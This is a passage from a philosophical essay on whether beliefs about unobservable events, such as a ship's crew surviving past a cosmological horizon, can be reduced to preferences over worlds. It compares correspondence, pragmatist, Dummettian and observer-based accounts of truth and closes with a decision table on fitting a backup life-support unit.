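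Frequencies are also facts. *What a reduction of “probability” probably looks like* describes a deterministic universe whose laws take input from an endless tape of pseudorandom ones and zeroes. Suppose a coin there lands tails when the next two symbols are both ones, and heads otherwise. If all four pairs are equally common, the coin lands heads three quarters of the time. Creatures that can't predict the tape will find 0.75 useful, and any that keep betting on tails at even odds will lose money.

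The post offers this as an alternative to Wei Dai's "degrees of caring". Wei Dai replied that it helps with events whose causes are too hard to calculate, but he wanted to know why we should think one kind of universe is more likely to exist than another. So even on Wei Dai's reading, the frequency of heads inside a world is a matter of fact, and only the weight of the whole world is open to interpretation.

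In *No interpretation of probability*, Schwarz (2017) defends a related position about physics, arguing that the probabilities in a scientific theory don't need ordinary truth conditions. On this view, the aim of such theories is to capture noisy relationships in the world, and they can do this while their probabilities remain uninterpreted. Someone could accept this and still think that the world really contains those relationships, so the position is much weaker than the strong reduction.

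Fewer facts survive when the worlds have no exact definition. Matolcsi cares about the most dramatic possible world, but he has no program that defines it. If Matolcsi called his grandparents more often, there may be no fact about what would happen under a deity who loves drama.

### The regress

An engineer who accepts the strong reduction still has to work out U(*f*, *w*). To justify fitting a second life-support unit, she has to believe it would keep the crew alive in worlds where ships continue past the horizon. That belief is about a consequence nobody on Earth will observe.

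She could try to reduce this belief too, by treating it as a readiness to bet on the unit. But the bet is good only if it would have certain consequences, so she now needs a belief about those. Each reduction replaces one belief about an unobserved consequence with another.

The reduction most naturally stops at mathematics. In a world defined by a program, the crew's survival follows from the rules and the starting conditions, whether or not anyone does the calculation. But nobody will ever run such a program as far as the ship's crossing, so the engineer is left with truths about programs that are as far out of reach as the colony was.

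UDT includes these truths explicitly, in the term M(*f*, *E*) of McAllister's formula. This term has to remain a degree of belief about how the programs would run. If it too were a degree of care, an engineer could skip testing the pump and care only about cases where it works.

The agent's own values are another stopping point, and they raise the same difficulty. Matolcsi may die before he has done much of the reflection that would settle his weights, yet he thinks his present guess at them can be better or worse. If so, there is a fact about where that reflection would have led, and he may never observe it.

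She could also stop asking for reasons and just act. Animals choose well without any theory of truth. She could then still say that she fitted the unit, but no longer that fitting it was the best policy.

None of this affects the weak reduction, because someone who accepts only that reduction can keep ordinary beliefs about consequences. The regress limits the strong reduction to facts about which world is actual, which makes it less ambitious than the slogan that all questions of fact are really questions about what to do.

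### What would make a belief about the crew true

Yudkowsky holds a correspondence theory, on which a belief is true if reality is the way the belief represents it. In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), he uses a psychology experiment in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Sally looks in the basket because she believes the marble is there, but it is in the box, so she doesn't find it. We therefore need separate words for what determines where she looks and what determines whether she finds the marble.

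The launchers have beliefs about the crew, but they will never get a result that could surprise them, so the marble example gives them no practical reason to want a concept of truth for this case. *The Fabric of Real Things* extends the theory anyway, on the ground that the way the universe is makes claims true or false. Yudkowsky does not define this in terms of arrangements of atoms, because no arrangement of atoms makes quantum mechanics true, or in terms of quantum fields, because physicists might replace them with something else. This leaves his notion of "the way the universe is" with fairly little content, but enough for a claim about the crew's survival to be true or false.

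In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates will finally agree. He acknowledged that some facts of history seem lost forever, but replied that we are not justified in assuming that a clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. An event horizon makes this reply harder to defend, because investigators on Earth will never reach the crew, however long they continue.

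Peirce could count the crew as investigators, since they can easily find out whether they are alive. But then the two groups settle different questions and never share their findings, so there is no opinion on which everyone agrees. If we ask instead what people would conclude with all the evidence from everywhere, we assume that there is a fact about what evidence exists beyond the horizon.

Ramsey's account looks more promising for someone who wants to explain truth through action. In 1927 he described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. We can call this a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. The belief is true if avoiding them is useful, and avoiding them is useful only if they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this into the view that a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it would satisfy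 the agent's desires.

Someone who wants a colony in the ship's target supercluster, and acts on the belief that the ship will get there, will succeed only if it arrives. If success means *seeing* that the colony exists, no launcher succeeds, so on this account the belief could never be true. If success means that the colony exists, the belief can be true, but its truth depends on the very fact the strong reduction was meant to remove.

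Whyte also needed to say what a desire is for without assuming the answer. He suggested looking at what normally makes the desire go away, as eating does for hunger. But the launchers' desire for the colony to thrive will last until they die, and a convincing film of a colony would make it go away as well as a real colony would.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett went furthest in tying truth to what people can recognize. In 1959 he discussed a dead man, Jones, who never met danger in his life. Dummett thought that if nothing we could ever learn would count for or against Jones having been brave, we had no right to assume that "Jones was brave" must be either true or false.

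The launchers have evidence that the crew will survive, because the ship is sound and they know the laws of physics. On a view like Dummett's, they can therefore assert that the crew will probably survive. But they have no evidence about whether the colony's hundredth child will be a girl, and a strict follower of Dummett would refuse to say that this question has an answer. That seems wrong, because the child's parents will know. In lectures published in 2004, Dummett himself moved towards allowing a statement to be true if someone in the right place could have verified it.

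Dummett's earlier view comes closest to the strong reduction, but for him evidence determines whether a person may assert something. If two people have the same evidence, caring about different worlds can't make them both right to assert opposite things.

### Starting from the observer

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller makes a more radical proposal that doesn't assume an external world at all. He takes "What will I see next?" to be a more basic question than "What is the world like?", partly because of quantum theory. According to Bell's theorem, physicists can't treat measurements as just revealing facts that were already there unless they give up another important principle, such as that influences are local.

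In this theory, Bob can't ask which of his many Boltzmann copies he is. An observer's state is a finite string of bits that encodes everything in the observer's memory, conscious or not, and everything the observer is perceiving. The chance **P**(*y*|*x*) that an observer in state *x* will next be in state *y* depends only on *x*, and simpler continuations are more likely.

He insists that **P** is not a degree of belief. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of being in a state of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. Its state may contain signs of the edge that it doesn't notice.

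If a simple computable law fits a long series of an observer's states, universal induction makes it increasingly likely that later states will fit it too. The observer's experience therefore continues as if there were an external world with simple probabilistic laws. Müller also considers how one observer appears in another's world. Earth's physics gives chances for what a crew member's brain will record next, and her own state gives chances for what she will experience next. He proves that these two sets of chances agree in a suitable long-run limit, which is how he recovers a shared objective reality.

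This implies that because a horizon is a relation between the ship and Earth, and crossing it doesn't change a crew member's state, crossing it doesn't change her chances. The launchers can't derive this from their own states alone, because those states would be the same if a law deleted distant ships.

The two kinds of chance can also disagree. Müller argues that in extreme situations, someone in our world might behave in ways that don't match any observer's own chances. He calls such a person a "probabilistic zombie". He also discusses "subjective immortality", where an observer's states continue after others have seen her die. An engineer who took this seriously would find it harder to say what a failed life-support system does to the crew.

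Müller's theory does not assume an external world at its foundation, but its chances are still facts, and someone who guesses them wrongly has made a mistake. The theory is therefore not a care reading, and giving up the assumption of an external world is not enough to turn belief into preference.

### What to do for the crew

Suppose that fitting the second life-support unit uses resources worth 1, on a scale where the crew's lives are worth 100, and that without it the main system has a 10% chance of failing after the crossing. In worlds where ships continue past the horizon, the unit is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, and in other worlds it is worth nothing. The engineers should fit it if the worlds where ships continue have more than a tenth of the total weight.

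| Account | What is true of the crew after the crossing | When to fit the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | They are alive or they aren't | If the engineers are more than 10% confident that ships continue |
| Peirce's end of inquiry | Whatever full investigation would find, if the crew's own counts | The same |
| Ramsey's success | They are alive if acting on that belief would succeed | The same |
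| Dummett's early view | What the evidence on Earth supports, and otherwise perhaps nothing | The same |
| *Law without law* | Each has certain chances of what she experiences next | If the engineers care about those experiences and the unit improves them enough |
| Weak reduction alone | Left open | If ships continue in more than a tenth of the weight |
| Strong reduction | They are alive in some worlds and not in others | If more than a tenth of the engineers' care goes to worlds where ships continue |

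Almost any engineer will fit the unit, whichever row she accepts. The accounts differ when an engineer doesn't fit it. For example, if an engineer gives the worlds where ships continue a weight of only 0.05, the unit is worth 0.5 to him and costs 1, so he leaves it out.

If there is a fact about what happens to the crew, and they die, realists can say that he was badly wrong about where the ship was going, and perhaps careless in his reasoning. On the strong reduction, he wasn't wrong about anything. He knew that in some worlds the crew would suffocate, and he had decided that those worlds hardly counted. The families can still blame him for indifference, but not for a mistake, and learning more physics would not have given him a reason to change his mind.
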